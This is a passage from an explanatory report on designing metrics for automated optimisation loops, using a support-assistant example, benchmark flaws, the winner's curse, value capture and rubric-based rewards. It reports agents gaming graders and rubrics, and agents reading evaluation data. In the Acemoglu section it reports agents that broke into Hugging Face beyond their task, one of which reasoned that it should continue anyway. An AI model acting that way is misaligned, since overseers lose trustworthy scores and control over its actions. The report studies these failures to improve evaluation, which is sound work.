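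The small search space looks like the least essential condition. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that rewrote whole training programs and, on one task, raised a language model's test score from 0.162 to 0.224. Ning, Li and colleagues agree with Phoenix that evaluation should take few resources, and they consider loops less suitable for questions whose evidence is subjective.

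A team can work through nine steps before it starts a loop. The evidence for them is uneven.

| Step | Main support |
|---|---|
| 1. Name who should benefit and how | Practitioners' experience |
| 2. Write the metric in full | Practitioners' experience |
| 3. Compare it with expert judgement | Official guidance and known scoring faults |
| 4. Look for useless outputs that score well | Direct tests of published benchmarks |
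| 5. Measure the noise | Statistical theory and experiments |
| 6. Set guardrail limits | Company cases and agent studies, mostly without a comparison |
| 7. Keep the evaluator out of reach | Incidents and one before-and-after comparison |
| 8. Reserve held-out tests | Controlled experiments |
| 9. Fix a stopping rule and review dates | Practitioners' experience |

### Naming who should benefit

Companies that run online experiments call the measure they use to judge the results the *overall evaluation criterion*, or OEC. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) defines it as a quantitative measure of the experiment's objective and shows how easily a company can pick a bad one. A bug in an experiment at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, gave users very poor results. Queries per user rose by over 10% and revenue per user by over 30%, because people had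 to search again and the advertisements looked more useful by comparison. Bing's executives had set its share of all searches and its revenue per search as long-term goals, so a team that used queries per user and revenue per user as the closest short-term measures would have kept the bug.

Kohavi and colleagues found a better criterion by splitting the number of queries into its parts:

queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session

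The number of users can't distinguish two versions, because the experiment's design fixes how many are in each group. Queries per session is ambiguous, because fewer queries may mean that people found the answer sooner or that they gave up. That leaves sessions per user, which became a key component of Bing's overall evaluation criterion (OEC) on the reasoning that satisfied users come back more often.

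That reasoning wouldn't apply to the support assistant, whose customers may come back because they are still locked out. A team therefore has to start from the people it means to help instead of borrowing another product's criterion. For the assistant, the goal might be that customers who have trouble with their accounts can use them again without having to ask for help twice. This goal puts the customer's result ahead of the company's savings on staff, and managers who disagree should say so before anyone builds a metric.

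A good OEC must also work within the length of an experiment. Kohavi, Tang and Xu (2020), in *Metrics for Experimentation and the Overall Evaluation Criterion*, require metrics that are measurable in the short term, and sensitive and timely enough to show a change. They add that people should believe the OEC affects long-term objectives. That belief is the weakest part, because the experiment usually ends too soon to test it.

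### Writing the metric in full

The team settles on "problem solved and not reopened within seven days", which the current assistant achieves 60% of the time. People could still disagree about what this phrase means, so the written definition needs more detail.

| Part | Definition for the support assistant |
|---|---|
| Unit | The first conversation about each problem |
| Population | Every customer who asks for help with an account, including those who leave mid-chat |
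| Success | The customer completes the blocked action and doesn't contact the company about it again |
| Time window | Seven days from the last message |
| Data source | Account records, plus contacts by chat, telephone and email |

Each line closes a gap in the measure. If every conversation counted separately, a customer who had four conversations about one fault would be counted four times. If only finished chats counted, the assistant could improve its score by driving difficult customers away early. Requiring a completed action matters most, because a customer's silence can mean either that the problem is solved or that the customer has given up.

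Test designers would ask whether this metric has *construct validity*, meaning that the score is good evidence for claims about what people want to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) breaks a test into a phenomenon, a task, a metric and a claim. In GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of school word problems, and the metric is the share of answers that exactly match the key. The score is better evidence for a claim about arithmetic word problems than for a claim about logical reasoning in general.

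Bean and colleagues examined 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences with the help of 29 expert reviewers. About 78% defined the phenomenon they measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. The study did not test whether benchmarks that include these steps predict real performance better.

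Test cases need to represent the range of cases the system will handle. Some mathematics benchmarks reuse questions from exams that forbid calculators. The examiners chose numbers that are easy to work with, so a good score doesn't predict how a model handles larger numbers. Similarly, if a support team tested its assistant only on stored password resets, a good score wouldn't predict how the assistant handles a request from a customer whose account has been suspended.

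Construct validity also depends on how a score relates to other scores. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that measures of the same thing should agree with one another (*convergent validity*) and that their correlations should separate it from other things (*discriminant validity*). The assistant's score should rise with experts' ratings of the same conversations. If it followed reply length more closely than those ratings, the team would have reason to suspect that it was measuring the wrong thing.

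### Comparing the metric with expert judgement

The next step is to have people who know the work judge a sample of cases without seeing the score. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends validating automated scores against human judgement on a representative sample, and warns that the decision to automate can push evaluators towards measuring whatever a machine can score. It is official advice from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union. Much of the paper's advice on definitions repeats Bean and colleagues' checklist almost word for word, so it shows that governments have adopted the checklist but adds little independent evidence for it.

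The experts need a written standard too. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) compares several ways of scoring customer-service agents, and it uses airline and retail tasks partly because each comes with a policy document. Without a written policy, nobody can check whether an evaluator measures compliance with it. If two experts disagree about whether "try again tomorrow" counts as a solution, the support team's definition has a gap, which the team should close before it blames the metric.

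The comparison can reveal scores that are too low as well as too high. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) describes a customer-service benchmark that graded a conversation only if it ended in certain ways. One agent often made the change the customer needed but ended the conversation differently, so it received no credit. Replaying its actions through the benchmark's scoring rule raised its accuracy on 41 tasks from 0.30 to 0.43.

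Suppose the support team's experts judge 200 conversations and agree with the metric on 180. The estimate of 90% agreement has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, which is precise enough for a first check. But the overall rate doesn't show whether the disagreements are spread evenly between versions, and an uneven spread can reverse which version appears better. The following figures are invented.

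| | Current assistant | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Solved, according to experts | 55% | 52% |
| Wrongly counted as solved | 5% | 12% |
| Score | 60% | 64% |

The new version scores four points higher on the metric, but the share of problems it solves is three points lower. A team that had validated the metric only on the current assistant would miss the drop, so it should repeat the check on any version it is about to adopt.

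### Looking for useless outputs that score well

A simple way to test a metric is to score a system that plainly does nothing useful. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, did this with τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle simulated customers' requests. Some of its airline tasks are impossible under the company's rules, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the correct result is to leave the database unchanged. An agent that returned only empty responses never changed the database, so it passed 38% of the airline tasks, compared with 35% for an agent based on GPT-4o.

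Zhu and colleagues distinguish two requirements for a benchmark. *Task validity* means that an agent can complete a task only if it has the ability being tested, and *outcome validity* means that a good score indicates a completed task. They applied their checklist to ten popular benchmarks and found flaws of each kind in seven.

The size of the problem varies even within one benchmark. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that doing nothing satisfies only 5 of τ-bench's 115 retail tasks. Small models can still benefit from such gaps by accident. According to *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version of the benchmark, Qwen3.5-4B ended half of its 150 airline trials with an empty response, and scores for models like it fell substantially once empty and malformed outputs counted as failures. An evaluator may even run the right check without using the result in the score.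 *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) describes an agent that submitted an empty file instead of a chapter summary. The benchmark's validity check marked the file invalid, but the benchmark still awarded it a perfect score.

The support team can test its measure by inventing useless assistants. One never replies. Another tells every customer that the fault will clear in eight days, which is just outside the seven-day window. A third transfers everyone to human staff and is credited with their work. The second fails if the measure requires a completed action. The team has to decide whether a transfer counts before it can score the third.

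The silent assistant is worth testing even if everyone expects it to fail, because it may score above zero. If 20% of customers fix the problem themselves within a week, it will score 20%, and the current assistant's help accounts for at most 40 points of its 60%. The team can estimate the silent assistant's score from conversations that failed to start because of a technical fault, without ignoring customers on purpose.

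### Measuring the noise

A score from a sample varies by chance. If a version's true success rate is *p* and the team scores *n* independent conversations, the standard error is:

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) = √(0.6 × 0.4/1,000) = 0.0155

A version that solves 60% of problems will therefore typically score within about 1.55 points of 60% on 1,000 conversations. That error may be tolerable for a single comparison, but a loop reports the best of many scores, which is probably inflated by chance.

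Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for how much the winner's measured gain overstates its true gain on average, if each round uses fresh test cases:

overstatement = (1 − *h*²) × *σ* × *κ*

Here *σ* is the spread of the measured scores, *h*² is the share of the variance that comes from real differences between variants, and *κ* is the expected highest value among as many draws from a standard bell curve as there are variants. If 100 variants are all as good as the baseline, *h*² is zero, *σ* is 1.55 points and *κ* is about 2.51. The best-scoring variant will then look about 3.9 points better than the baseline.

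| Conversations per variant | Standard error | Lead of the best of 10 identical variants | Lead of the best of 100 identical variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 3.1 points | 4.8 points | 7.8 points |
| 1,000 | 1.55 points | 2.4 points | 3.9 points |
| 4,100 | 0.77 points | 1.2 points | 1.9 points |

Luck can also hide a real improvement. Suppose each of the 100 variants is tested on 1,000 conversations, and one truly solves 63% of problems while the rest solve 60%. The better one would come first only about 30% of the time, and would be in the top ten about 75% of the time.

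To find out how many conversations a fair comparison needs, the team must choose the smallest improvement it cares about. The usual calculation for comparing two rates is:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]/(*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when there is no difference. The 0.84 gives 80% *power*, the chance of detecting the difference if it exists. With *p*₁ at 60% and *p*₂ at 63%, each version needs about 4,100 conversations. Detecting a rise to only 61% would take about 37,500 for each, because an effect one-third the size needs roughly nine times as much data.

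These formulas assume that conversations are independent, but they aren't if one faulty update locks out hundreds of customers on the same morning. Kohavi and colleagues recommend continual *A/A tests*, in which two groups get the same version. At the standard significance threshold, about 5% of these tests should show a significant difference. If many more do, the noise is larger than the formulas imply or the experiment has a fault.

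The worry about luck matters more because most changes aren't improvements. Kohavi and colleagues report that only a third of the ideas Microsoft tested improved the metric they were meant to improve. In Hu and Tang's main experiments, language models rewrote their own instructions. The first rewrite often helped, but after that only 4% to 39% of rewrites improved on the version they would replace.

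### Setting guardrail limits

A *guardrail metric* is a second measure with a limit that a change must not breach, however much the main metric improves. Bing (2013) gives an example from a test of extra links in advertisements. The aim was to raise revenue per user without worsening key measures of user engagement. The first version raised revenue, and a team that looked only at revenue would have launched it. But it breached the guardrail, probably because it took up more of the page. Bing then showed fewer advertisements per search to make room, and the change still earned tens of millions of dollars a year with no measurable effect on users.

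Guardrails work in automated loops too. In one of Ning and colleagues' tasks, agents tried to train an image classifier faster, but a result counted only if average accuracy was at least 96%. One attempt took 25.17 seconds but fell just short of the required accuracy. This showed the agents what to repair, and a later agent restored the lost accuracy and finished in 25.15 seconds, compared with 26.36 for the starting program.

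Some harms need a firm limit because a weighted score lets large enough gains elsewhere offset them. Jain and Linares (2026), in *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy*, had an agent develop software that steers a spacecraft to a docking point without entering a forbidden zone. The score heavily penalised time in the zone, but the researchers also rejected any version that entered it in their tests. Both studies show that a loop can improve under a firm limit, but neither ran the same loop without the limit, so the amount of harm it prevented is unknown.

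The support team might require that locked-out customers do no worse than before, so that gains on easy billing questions can't hide worse results for these customers. It would certainly need a limit on how often the system gives someone access to another person's account. Such events are rare, so a small test can't measure their rate precisely. If none occurs in 1,000 conversations, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000. The team should therefore test account security separately, with staged attempts to get into other people's accounts.

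A guardrail also permits any loss up to its limit. If the team allows the average wait to rise from two minutes to five, it should expect an optimiser to use all three extra minutes when that improves the score. The limit should be a level that customers would accept permanently.

### Keeping the evaluator out of reach

An optimiser that can change its evaluator or see the right answers can raise its score more easily that way than by doing the work. Hamin and Edelman, of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, advise people who run evaluations to close loopholes, state the rules clearly and read records of what the agents did, using an AI tool to search the records if there are too many to read.

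Askarbekuly and colleagues turned the failures in their experiments with Quran recordings into five design rules:

1. Hold out evaluation data that the loop never touches, have people score the final program on it, and report the gap between the two scores.
2. Keep the right answers out of the feedback. An error report may show the input and the program's prediction, but not the correct result.
3. Isolate each run by how it is built, and don't rely on instructions. Every run should get a fresh copy of the files, with no shared history, earlier logs or test data.
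4. Check the agent's own memory and settings after every run, because they can carry information from one run to the next.
5. Report the parts of a score separately, and write down predictions before the experiment. Both mattered when the team interpreted its held-out results.

The first three rules have the best support as a set, because the memorising stopped once the team applied them together. The fourth is based on two incidents, neither of which affected a result.

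Ning and colleagues followed the same principle and kept all measurement outside the code that agents could edit. In the speed task, a separate script timed each run, so a program couldn't misreport its own time.

For the support assistant, the loop may rewrite the instructions and the wording of replies, but it should have no access to the account records, the rule that decides whether two contacts concern the same problem, or the assignment of customers to versions. The assistant also needs a restriction, because if it can close tickets and the metric counts closed tickets as solved problems, it can raise its own score during an ordinary conversation.

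### Testing the winner on new cases

Hu and Tang's experiments give the clearest evidence for held-out tests. They let language models improve their own instructions on a small set of questions, then tested the results on 600 questions not used in that process. With 16 questions in the selection set, the final score on that set was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on the held-out questions. With 256, the difference was 1 to 5 points.

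The exaggeration is most serious when the starting version is already good, as it often is in a working product. The table shows percentage-point gains over such starting versions. TREC involves sorting questions by type, and Banking77 involves sorting bank customers' requests. GEPA is a published program for improving instructions.

| Method and task | Questions used for selection | Reported gain | Held-out gain |
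|---|---|---|---|
| Simple loop, TREC | 16 | 12.5 | −2.2 |
| Simple loop, Banking77 | 16 | 14.1 | 0.0 |
| Simple loop, TREC | 256 | 5.4 | 4.3 |
| Simple loop, Banking77 | 256 | 3.3 | 1.8 |
| GEPA, TREC | 16 | 25.0 | 1.6 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 16 | 25.0 | 4.1 |

A team using the simple loop with 16 questions would have reported a large improvement on both tasks, even though performance had not improved on either. Each simple-loop row is an average of only four runs, but the reported gains were also exaggerated in four more runs.

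Wrongly accepting a change as an improvement also misdirects later experiments. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) found that in a competition to train a model quickly, 60% of agents' follow-up experiments (194 of 324) built on an improvement that wasn't real.

Several research loops now re-run promising versions with fresh *seeds*, the numbers that determine the random choices in a run. In *AutoScientists* (2026), a new version replaces the current best if it leads by more than two standard deviations of the run-to-run noise. A smaller lead needs confirmation on a second seed. Because both runs contain noise, a re-run of an unchanged program would lead by more than two standard deviations about 8% of the time. Jain and Linares set a stricter test by averaging the winner over several fresh seeds and requiring that average to beat the baseline by two standard deviations. They then undid the agent's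 changes one at a time. Four of the nine changes seemed to contribute nothing individually, but removing all four together made the result worse, so they kept all four.

Re-running a test can raise a score as well as lower it. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, a 2026 study of automatically designed rewards, re-tested three finalists from each of two search methods. Scores fell for all three finalists from one method and rose for all three from the other. Selection on noisy scores explains the falls but not the rises, which may have come from differences between the two sets of seeds.

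Confirming changes on separate questions makes the reported gain more accurate, but it may not make the product better. Hu and Tang tried choosing each change on half of the questions and confirming it on the other half. Over whole runs, this method scored 1.6 points lower than keeping whatever scored best, a difference small enough to be chance. Splitting a small set leaves less data for each decision. It takes less work to leave the optimisation loop unchanged and check only the final reported gain. Scoring the first and last versions on 64 unused questions removed the average exaggeration and cut the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7. An error of that size can still hide a gain of a few points, so a team that needs to detect one should use several hundred questions. The tests covered written instructions and fairly small models, and the results for coding agents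 could differ.

The support team could screen 100 variants on 1,000 conversations each, re-run the top ten on 4,100 new conversations each, and then compare the leader with the current assistant on another 4,100 each. It should report only the last comparison. If one variant truly solved 63% of problems and the others 60%, this plan would find and confirm the better variant nearly three times in five. The plan would take about 149,000 conversations, or 15 weeks for a company that handles 10,000 a week.

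The seven-day metric therefore fails Phoenix's second condition, that evaluation should take little time and few resources. The team could screen variants with a model that reads old conversations and predicts which replies would have solved the problem, and use live customers only for the final test. The loop would then optimise the predicted score, which needs the same checks as any other proxy. If the team repeatedly uses the final test to choose between variants, that test also becomes part of the loop, and the team needs new cases.

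### When to stop and when to review the metric

A team should fix the length of a test before it sees any results. Kohavi and colleagues describe an experiment whose cumulative effect climbed for four days, so that a straight line through the points suggested it would soon turn positive. They say such a trend is often to be expected and doesn't show that users are warming to the change, although a feature's owners tend to read it that way. A team that stopped the test as soon as the trend looked good would be counting an ordinary fluctuation as a success.

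Loops also need limits on their total effort. Jain and Linares stop theirs when it reaches its target, runs out of time or money, fails three times in a row, or goes six runs without a gain larger than the noise. If the agent asks to stop before reaching the target, they let it stop only after at least six experiments covering four kinds of change. Askarbekuly and colleagues told their agents to stop after about 15 experiments without improvement. These limits are sensible, but neither team compared its rule with another.

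None of these rules would detect that the metric had stopped tracking the goal, because the score may still be rising when that happens. The support team could add a rule that after every ten accepted changes, its experts rate 200 new conversations without knowing which version produced them. The loop would stop if their ratings had fallen while the score had risen. With samples of 200, a fall of a few points could be chance, so the team might collect more ratings before discarding the version.

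The team should set a date to review the metric. The first review might come after three months, when the team can check whether problems counted as solved after seven days had returned by day thirty. The team should also search again for useless assistants that would score well, since a new feature may have created a new shortcut. A change in the product, such as a new way to log in, is a reason to review the metric early.

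The written plan should also say who can halt a launch when the numbers look good but the experts are uneasy. OpenAI's managers faced that conflict with the GPT-4o update and chose to launch. For the support assistant, the company could give this authority to someone whose own targets don't depend on the score, and require the team to investigate any specific complaint from an expert before release.

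## Whether every goal should be reduced to a number

The nine steps assume that a team can express its goal as a metric. This assumption is easier to accept when the goal is unlocking an account than when it is good advice, learning or well-being. Some people think a team should not automate work towards a goal like these until it can measure the goal with a number. Others would trust numbers only in narrow tasks, use a written list of criteria, or let people overrule the score.

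### The case for requiring a number

Without a number, nobody can tell whether a change is an improvement. A team that rewrites its tutoring assistant every week will tend to think each new version is better. Such judgments are often wrong, as Microsoft found when it tested its own ideas. Phoenix's rule that a loop needs a written score follows from this argument.

A number also lets outsiders check a claim. A parent can't easily check a company's assurance that its assistant "teaches better". If the company says that 60% of pupils can now solve a new fractions problem unaided, up from 50%, another school can repeat the test. This argument still holds if existing measures have faults that people can repair. Moritz Hardt, who has written a book on AI benchmarks, thinks they are fundamentally broken but fixable, according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a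 Dark Art* (2026).

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen makes the best-known argument against reducing every goal to a number in *Value Capture* (2024), but he accepts that shared numerical targets are sometimes justified. He describes a lightly fictionalised campaign to protect the humanities at his university, in which staff demanded 5% more posts and a 20% rise in the representation of people of colour. Nguyen also wanted to ask for creative work, but a changing group of representatives could not have tracked creativity for years. He thinks that goals such as cutting carbon emissions and vaccinating more people justify a shared target despite its drawbacks.

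A team needs evidence, and a number is only one kind. For example, a teacher can read two essays that a pupil wrote months apart, with the dates hidden, and explain which is better. Counting many such verdicts does produce a number, but a team can use it to check its work without making it the target of an optimisation loop. Nguyen does not object to using metrics as information.

### When a metric replaces the value behind it

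Goodhart's law is about a measure that stops tracking a goal. Nguyen's worry is that people stop caring about the goal, so nobody is left to notice that the measure has failed. He calls this *value capture*. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People and groups have values that are rich, subtle or still forming, such as wanting a good education.
2. An institution or a technology offers them a simplified version, usually a number.
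3. They adopt the number unchanged, and it comes to dominate their decisions.
4. Values serve people best when they adjust them in the light of experience.
5. People can't adjust an institution's metric in this way, because it has to mean the same thing everywhere.
6. They therefore end up with values that fit their lives badly, even if they chose the metric freely.

The first three steps define value capture and the rest explain the harm. Nguyen draws on the philosopher Elijah Millgram for the fourth step. Millgram argues that people try out goals and learn from interest or boredom whether the goals suit them. Nguyen was miserable when he tried to move up the difficulty scale for rock climbs. He began to enjoy climbing when he aimed for elegant movement instead.

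The fifth step gives the reason a better metric wouldn't solve the problem. Nguyen takes an example from the historian Theodore Porter. England once measured land in hides, and a hide was enough land to support an average family. Hides reflected what land was worth to the people living on it, but only locals could say how large a hide was in a particular valley. A distant official could administer acres, because an acre is the same size everywhere, whatever the quality of the soil. Institutions need measures that are uniform in this way, and that uniformity makes them poor personal values.

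Nguyen's main case is the law school rankings published by *US News and World Report*. The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder found that many applicants used to ask what they wanted from a legal education, but after the rankings appeared, most aimed for the highest-ranked school they could enter. Nguyen acknowledges that some applicants were responding sensibly to incentives, since employers also look at the rankings. The United Nations' Human Development Index is a clearer example because a higher rank brought no concrete reward. Governments still became eager to climb it, even though its makers had called the ranking a gross oversimplification.

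The people who run an optimisation loop, unlike the loop itself, have richer values that they can lose. Facebook was reluctant to accept a fall in "meaningful social interactions", its proxy for well-being. This resembles what Nguyen calls *application capture*, in which people keep describing their goal in the old words but judge success by the metric. He contrasts it with controlled use, in which people regularly ask whether a proxy still serves them and change or drop it if it doesn't. Updating the proxy, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell recommend, would be one form of controlled use.

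The argument would be weaker if most people who adopt a metric avoided being captured by it. Nguyen treats this as an empirical question and says that capture is common, but his evidence is mostly case studies and personal observation, which can't show how often it happens. The argument would also be weaker if captured people did better. Researchers could test this by randomly giving new language learners an app with or without points, then finding out a year later who speaks the language, who enjoys it and who has quit. The fourth step would also be weaker if boredom turned out to be a bad guide, as it may be in the first month of learning the violin.

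The fifth step could fail for a technical reason. Nguyen says that large organisations lose local detail with their current methods. A language model can write different criteria for every question, which a central office with a spreadsheet could not do. That might give institutions a measure closer to the hide, though they would still choose who writes the criteria.

### Simpler metrics in smaller domains

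In *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter*, the economist Daron Acemoglu proposes keeping numerical metrics but making them simpler and harder to game. He also proposes confining models to clearly defined domains such as legal work. Project Syndicate published the essay in September 2026, and Social Europe republished it in October.

Acemoglu draws his evidence from how AI agents have behaved. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while pursuing a task. One agent recognised in its reasoning log that the attack was out of scope but decided to continue because "task impossible, peers doing it". Anthropic attributed its own agents' breaches to recklessness in the narrow pursuit of a task. Acemoglu also cites the history of social media, where companies chased growth and a few narrow metrics.

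These incidents show that capable agents sometimes pursue a task past the limits people set. They don't show which part of the training caused this. The remark about peers suggests that the agents were also influencing one another.

Developers use reinforcement learning to train one large model for coding, then law, then mathematics, and each round changes the whole model. Acemoglu suspects that each new metric may cause a type of "overfitting" that adds a skill but distorts the model's behaviour elsewhere. He says nobody can know for sure because the models are so complex and opaque.

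Researchers could test the idea by training copies of one model with and without a narrow reward, then comparing them on unrelated tasks. The closest results so far are small and mixed. Damani and colleagues found that rewarding only correct answers worsened calibration on unfamiliar tests, which fits the idea, but Sahoo found that sycophancy training had no significant effect on calibration.

A simple metric leaves a lot out, which does the least harm in a narrow domain where little else matters. This is why bits per byte works well for training a model to predict text. Legal work is broader. A program can check whether a cited case exists, but not whether a client should settle, so a simple metric suits checking citations much better than giving advice.

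In *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*, the economist Joshua Gans (2026) objects that confining models to safe domains is "anti-experimentation". He argues that under such a rule most of today's uses of AI would never have appeared, and a few organisations would control what anyone could try. He would rather deal with harms as they arise, as societies do with people's faults. He also points out that a model can be both distorted and extremely capable, so evidence of distortion is no reason to stop worrying about capability.

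Gans's approach is strongest where users notice a fault quickly and can undo the damage. It is weaker for a tutoring assistant that lets pupils copy answers, because a school might not discover the problem until the end of the year.

### Turning a rubric into a reward

A *rubric* is a written list of criteria, like the marking scheme for an essay. It lets a team describe a good answer in several sentences instead of finding one quantity to count. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) used rubrics to train a model on medical and scientific questions, many of which have no single correct answer.

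For each question, a strong language model wrote between 7 and 20 criteria, using a reference answer as a guide. A second model, the grader, then decided whether an answer met each one. The reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

reward = Σ *w*ⱼ*c*ⱼ / Σ *w*ⱼ

Here *w*ⱼ is the weight of criterion *j*, and *c*ⱼ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. Gunjal and colleagues gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and those about avoiding a common pitfall 0.9. A made-up rubric for one reply from a tutoring assistant might use the same weights.

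| Criterion | Weight | Reply 1 | Reply 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifies the pupil's mistake | 1.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Asks the pupil to try the next step | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Encourages the pupil | 0.3 | No | Yes |
| Avoids giving away the answer | 0.9 | Yes | No |
| Reward | | 0.90 | 0.45 |

In training, the model wrote 16 answers to each question, and reinforcement learning made the higher-scoring ones more likely. In the best version, the grader read all the criteria and gave a single mark out of ten instead of using the formula. Compared with training on a grader that had no rubric, this method raised the model's scores by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. One fixed rubric for every question did worse than rubrics written for each question.

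A further experiment compared ways of producing the mark, using 1,000 HealthBench conversations kept out of training.

| What the grader had | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| The question and answer only | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

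A reference answer or a rubric alone added about 8 points, and the two together added 12. Gunjal and colleagues' weakest rubric method beat the reference answer by 0.3 points, which doesn't support their claim that it was significantly better.

A larger reason for caution is that, in the main comparison, GPT-4o-mini graded the model's answers both in training and in the HealthBench test, so the trained model may partly have learned what that grader accepts. The gain on GPQA-Diamond is smaller but more convincing, because that test has an answer key.

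### Gaming the rubric

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) investigated that risk in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a small model using either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the grader, and had three leading models check the results. Every 25 training steps, they counted the criteria that the grader had newly marked as met but all three checkers rejected.

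| Grader and subject | Agreement with the checkers before training | New credits that the checkers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, medicine | 83% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini, science | 76% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medicine | 92% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B, science | 92% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The 83% agreement figure describes answers that nobody had yet optimised for the grader. By the end of training, most of the new credits in medicine were undeserved. On HealthBench, the model trained with the weak grader peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with the strong grader was still improving.

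The graders made three kinds of mistake in roughly equal numbers. They accepted answers that met only half of a two-part requirement, gave credit for points the answer only implied, or accepted answers that were on topic but didn't make the required point. The stronger grader made about a seventh as many mistakes, in similar proportions.

A better grader can't fix a rubric that omits part of the goal. Even with a strong grader, judges who used the rubrics preferred the trained model's answers, while judges without rubrics preferred the original model's. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. Both sets of judges were language models, so these results don't prove that the answers got worse for people, but they do show that rubric scores can rise while overall quality falls.

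The tutoring rubric has a similar weakness. Reply 2 gives away the answer and earns 0.45. If it also ended with "Now you try", a grader could credit it for asking the pupil to take the next step, and the reward would rise to 0.69 even though the pupil would have nothing left to work out.

Researchers have started to look for remedies. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) plant known biases in a grader so that they can see when a model begins to exploit them. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random subset of the criteria at each training step, so the target varies. That may discourage a model from fitting individual criteria too closely, but it can't add criteria missing from the rubric. *RubricArmor* (2026) aims to repair faulty rubrics before training begins.

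### People who can block a release

The case for a human veto is that people can recognise faults they never thought to put in a metric or rubric. OpenAI's testers did this with the GPT-4o update, and the company later decided to let such concerns block a launch. A veto also doesn't give an optimiser a continuous score to maximise.

Human reviewers are inconsistent, however. In Mahmoud and colleagues' study, agreement among human graders was far from perfect, and about the same as agreement between the graders and the leading models. A veto may therefore depend on who reviews a version. It can also protect the reviewers' own interests. Teachers, for example, may object to a tutoring assistant because it threatens their jobs. Requiring reviewers to name the harm they expect would help to distinguish these vetoes from well-founded ones.

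Human review is also slow. A teacher who needs ten minutes to read a tutoring session can read about 40 in a working day. Reading 40 sessions from each of 100 versions would take that teacher 100 working days. A team can therefore have people review the few versions it might release, but not every step of an optimisation loop.

The third drawback is pressure from good-looking figures. Nguyen argues that people tend to believe whatever is easy to take in, and numbers are very easy to take in. He has seen groups agree that they cared most about something vague, such as curiosity, and then base their daily decisions on whatever clear metric was available. His example is a philosophy department captured by its university's focus on student evaluation scores. A reviewer who says "it feels wrong" at a meeting about a four-point gain is at a disadvantage. Reviewers could record their verdicts before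 they see the scores, which requires no extra work.

It is hard to tell whether a veto works, because a blocked version never reaches the public, so there is no record of the harm or benefit it would have caused. A company could try some blocked versions with a small group of volunteers, where the risk is low. But it would need a measure to judge the result, so numbers are useful even to a team that relies on human judgement.

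### A tutoring assistant with three versions

Suppose a company wants a tutoring assistant to help pupils learn mathematics and is considering three designs. Drill gives pupils practice questions in the style of the exam, Solver shows a full solution as soon as a pupil gets stuck, and Coach asks pupils to explain their reasoning before it helps. In this invented example, pupils who use the company's current assistant average 71% on a test.

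| | Drill | Solver | Coach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score, end-of-unit test | 76% | 68% | 70% |
| Average pupil rating, out of 5 | 3.8 | 4.6 | 3.3 |
| Teachers who prefer it | 20% | 10% | 70% |

A company that required a number would release Drill if it used the test and Solver if it used the ratings. A careful defender of numbers would reject both measures and propose a better one, such as pupils' scores six weeks later on unfamiliar problems attempted without the assistant. This might show whether the teachers were right about Coach. But it would take too long to use at every step of an optimisation loop, and it would not measure whether pupils had come to enjoy mathematics or dread it.

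Acemoglu's approach would limit the assistant to one topic, such as fractions, and score it on whether pupils can answer new questions unaided. This suits fractions well, and the limit would also stop the assistant from giving bad advice about a pupil's friendships. But the company would need a different plan for teaching essay writing.

With a rubric, teachers could reward the behaviour they value in Coach, such as asking pupils for an explanation. The assistant might then learn to ask for explanations and ignore the replies. The company could reduce this risk by adding an exact check that the mathematics is right, and by comparing rubric scores with what pupils can do later. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, describes work in which combining exact checks for closed problems with rubrics for open questions worked better than using either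 alone.

Teachers with a veto could block Drill because its pupils recite methods they don't understand, and Solver because its pupils copy. Someone can test the first objection by asking Drill's pupils to explain a method or apply it to an unfamiliar problem. If they do as well as Coach's pupils, the teachers should reconsider.

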